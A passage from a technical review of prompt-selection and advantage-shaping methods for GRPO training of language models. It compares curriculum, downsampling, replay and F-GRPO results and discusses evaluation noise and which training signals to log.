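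The size of the gain also depended on the LoRA rank, a setting unrelated to prompt selection. All the mathematics runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. When Koyluoglu doubled the rank of these matrices (a measure of their capacity) at 8 × 8, the gain fell from 2.01 points to 0.48.

### Simpler alternatives and the cost of sorting

Koyluoglu also compared the curriculum with other ways of choosing prompts at 8 × 8:

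| Method | Accuracy | Rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 40.24% | 64 |
| Prompts solved 1–7 times out of 8 before training | 41.22% | 64 |
| Fixed weights that favour harder prompts | 41.57% | 64 |
| Curriculum | 42.25% | 64 |
| Dynamic sampling | 42.51% | 137 |

Dynamic sampling used 2.1 times as many rollouts as the other methods but took only about 1.7 times as long (7.8 hours, compared with 4.4 to 4.8).

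The baseline in this table is weak. With the same 64 rollouts per step, random selection with a 4 × 16 batch scored 41.64%, above both fixed selection rules and 0.6 points below the curriculum. A team that isn't yet using its best batch shape should probably change that before trying a selection method.

Sorting the prompts took 303,760 rollouts, as many as 19 training runs use at 8 × 8. Koyluoglu counts this separately because every later run on the same prompts can reuse the result. For a single run, it could cancel the saving. With Qwen3-4B, the curriculum scored 57.6% after 32,000 training rollouts, or about 336,000 rollouts including the sorting. Random selection with 64 prompts per step scored 58.2% at its best checkpoint, after 153,600 rollouts. However, sorting needs less compute per rollout than training because it involves no policy updates.

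When the curriculum also used 64 prompts per step, the two methods performed equally well at the end of training. These are single runs, but they leave open whether the advantage holds at larger batch sizes.

### Fewer unanimous groups don't guarantee higher accuracy

The curriculum removed more than half of the unanimous groups in every batch shape, but the share it removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. It removed about the same share at 4 × 4, where it had its largest loss in accuracy, as at 32 × 4, where it had its largest gain. A lower share of unanimous groups therefore shows that the selector works as designed, but accuracy has to be tested separately.

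Variety of difficulty within a step predicted the gain much better, with a correlation of 0.88. To test whether variety caused the gain, Koyluoglu spread the prompts in each 4 × 4 step more evenly over the bins. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points, less than half of the 2.0 points expected from the correlation, so other differences between the batch shapes probably matter too.

Before training, the model always failed 34.3% of the prompts and always solved 17.1%. The curriculum almost never chose either kind, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from skipping solved prompts.

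The results on other tasks were mixed. On a programming task, the curriculum reached 71.9% after 32,000 rollouts, compared with 70.6% for random selection. It scored one point higher than random selection on HumanEval+ and 1.5 points lower on MBPP+, two separate programming benchmarks.

Koyluoglu also trained a financial research agent whose reports earned partial credit, and only 1.1% of its groups were unanimous. The curriculum came within half a point of random selection's final score using 45% as many rollouts, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to +2.6 points. Each method was run once, and further training with the curriculum brought no improvement.

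### SLAI T-Rex-V2: three fixes on a large model

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) tested three fixes on a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model had to turn descriptions of planning problems, such as scheduling and routing, into code for an optimisation solver. The verifier ran the code and compared the result with a reference value. Wrong answers scored between 0 and −0.15, depending on how badly the code failed.

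Each run lasted 200 updates, with 32 prompts and a nominal 256 rollouts per update. The team compared plain GRPO, without division by the standard deviation, with three changes:

- Downsample gives a prompt two rollouts instead of eight if all its answers were correct at the last visit. Other prompts get the spare rollouts, up to 16 each, so the total stays the same.
- Replay replaces one answer in an all-wrong group with a stored correct answer.
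- Virtual Reward subtracts 0.1 instead of the group mean in an all-wrong group, which makes every advantage negative. Unlike AVSPO, it adds no made-up rewards.

Only Downsample targets solved prompts. The table gives accuracy on 354 validation items, along with average entropy and answer length over the last ten updates.

| Method | Before training | Best checkpoint | Update 200 | Entropy | Tokens per answer |
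|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 40.1% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 0.044 | 2,729 |
| Downsample | 34.5% | 49.2% | 48.9% | 0.057 | 2,129 |
| Replay | 37.3% | 49.7% | 42.7% | 0.058 | 3,118 |
| Virtual Reward | 33.9% | 47.2% | 44.4% | 0.132 | 6,247 |

None of the changes beat plain GRPO's best score, and the team kept plain group-mean GRPO in its main recipe. That was sensible because plain GRPO is simpler, but the results don't show that Downsample fails. Plain GRPO's best checkpoint solved three more items than Downsample's, but at update 200 plain GRPO solved three fewer than Downsample.

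The first column shows how noisy the measurements were. All four runs started from the same weights, but their scores before training differed by up to 6.2 points. The team attributes this to small numerical differences between runs that could change which parts of the network processed a token. If the team had reported gains from each run's starting score, Downsample would have gained 14.4 points and plain GRPO 7.9, but most of that gap comes from the difference in starting scores.

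Downsample also affected only the last two thirds of training, because the model didn't return to any solved prompts until update 69. From that update on, it gave 90.9% of the rollouts to prompts that weren't marked as solved, compared with 64.2% under an equal split. As in Koyluoglu's experiment, moving rollouts away from solved prompts didn't by itself raise accuracy. All four runs used the same learning rate, which may have suited some methods better than others.

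Training reward would have been misleading here. Over the last ten updates, it averaged lower with Downsample (0.701) than with plain GRPO (0.783), mainly because Downsample gave fewer rollouts to easy prompts.

### Small tests and unusual models

AIME has 30 questions, so solving one more of them raises Pass@k by 3.3 points. Sampling more answers per question makes Pass@1 more precise for those 30 questions, but doesn't make them more representative of other problems.

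In Koyluoglu's 32 × 4 runs, the curriculum gained 3.9 points on AIME 2025, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 7.2, and lost 0.5 points on AIME 2024. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, it gained 1.0 points, with a narrower interval of 0.3 to 1.6. At 8 × 8, a gain of 2.6 points on AIME 2025 after 250 steps became a loss of 0.5 points by step 500. A test should therefore rely mainly on a set of several hundred problems and compare the methods problem by problem.

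The choice of model can also hide the effect of a fix. Baroian and Berger trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same 32 prompts at every step, and it did as well as or better than the same model trained on 13,000. They attribute this to an effect described in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025). They say Qwen2.5 models improve even when the rewards are random, while Llama and OLMo models don't, for reasons not yet understood. They suspect that the success of single-prompt training depends on the same effect. This fits the one-example experiment described earlier, in which a wrong reference answer also helped this model, though less than the right one.

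The 32-prompt run shows that the choice of prompts made little difference to this model, so the model is poorly suited to testing prompt selection. The run used real rewards, so it doesn't directly test random ones. Baroian and Berger discarded their tuning results on this model and used other models for their main experiments, after small checks that random rewards didn't help those models.

A run with random rewards is a useful extra control for any model. If accuracy rises nearly as much as it does with real rewards, the model is probably recovering abilities it already had, such as finishing or formatting its answers. The test should also include a second model family, since all of Koyluoglu's mathematics runs used Qwen3 models.

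### When Pass@1 rises and Pass@k falls

A model can become more accurate on average while solving fewer problems when allowed many attempts at each. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in groups of eight. Average Pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.9% to 37.3%, but Pass@256 fell from 70.5% to 64.1%.

They attribute this to the limited size of a group. Suppose the policy solves a problem by a common method 50% of the time and by a rare one 1% of the time. A group of eight then has a 92% chance of containing both right and wrong answers but none that use the rare method. The update raises the probability of the correct answers in the group, and some of that probability can come from the rare method. Over many updates, the policy may lose methods that it needs for harder problems.

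Groups of two preserved Pass@256 best, at 75.0%, because they seldom contained both correct and incorrect answers and so changed the policy less. Groups of 32 reached 70.1%, probably because they included rare methods more often. A fix that produces more mixed groups could therefore raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@k.

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share correct)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5, so a group with seven correct answers out of eight gets 35% of its usual weight. On mathematics, this raised Pass@256 to 70.3% and Pass@1 to 38.6%, but plain GRPO with its learning rate lowered to match the average reduction in the advantages reached 69.2% and 37.8%. Most of the improvement in Pass@256 therefore came from smaller updates, which is another reason to tune the learning rate for every method. On the other benchmarks, the lower learning rate accounted for much less of the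 improvement.

For nearly solved prompts, it also helps to report the share of problems that the model solves in every attempt. If a problem's success rate rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of solving it 16 times out of 16 rises from 19% to 85%, while Pass@16 stays at almost 100%. Averaged over Koyluoglu's ten batch shapes, the curriculum raised the share solved in all 16 attempts from 14.2% to 15.1%, while the share solved at least once was 75.0%, compared with 75.5% for random selection. The curriculum made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve without extending the range it could solve.

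### Signs of harm to log

The program should log the same measurements for the fix and for plain GRPO, since entropy and answer length also change in ordinary training.

| Sign | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls faster than with plain GRPO | The policy is settling on fewer solutions | Pass@k |
| Entropy keeps rising | Updates push answers down without favouring better ones, or a bonus is too strong | Held-out accuracy and the size of the bonus |
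| Answers keep getting longer | The loss favours long wrong answers, or the policy is padding | Share of answers cut off at the length limit |
| Intrinsic advantages grow relative to verified ones | The second reward is taking over from correctness | Total absolute advantage from each source |
| Accuracy falls on retired prompts | The policy is forgetting | New answers to a random sample of them |

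Falling entropy isn't always harmful. In Jiang and colleagues' Miner runs, it fell quickly just as accuracy began to jump. Falling entropy is more worrying if Pass@k falls too.

In the Virtual Reward run, the method at first improved both training reward and validation accuracy. Later, its entropy reached three times that of plain GRPO and its answers became 2.3 times as long, while validation accuracy declined. The team suggests that the constant negative advantages made failed answers less likely without directing the policy toward better ones. The software also divided each answer's advantage by its length, so each token in a 6,000-token wrong answer got a third of the penalty of a token in a 2,000-token one. Training reward stayed high throughout the decline, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

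For intrinsic rewards, the program should sum the absolute advantages over all tokens in the batch, separately for the verifier and the intrinsic reward. All-correct groups alone can't be used to compare the two, because the verifier's advantages there are always zero. No single ratio between the sums is safe for every method. Miner crashed without its very small cap, but Reasoning Arena improved accuracy with judged groups that counted about as much as mixed ones.

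Accuracy on retired prompts will probably be below 100% at the first recheck even if the policy has forgotten nothing, because some of them gave all-correct groups by luck. In the earlier example of 120 prompts with success rates of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, those that gave all-correct groups of eight would average about 96% on new answers. The first recheck, done soon after retirement, is therefore a better baseline than 100%. If accuracy later falls from that baseline, and a plain GRPO run tested on the same prompts shows the same decline, retirement probably isn't the cause.
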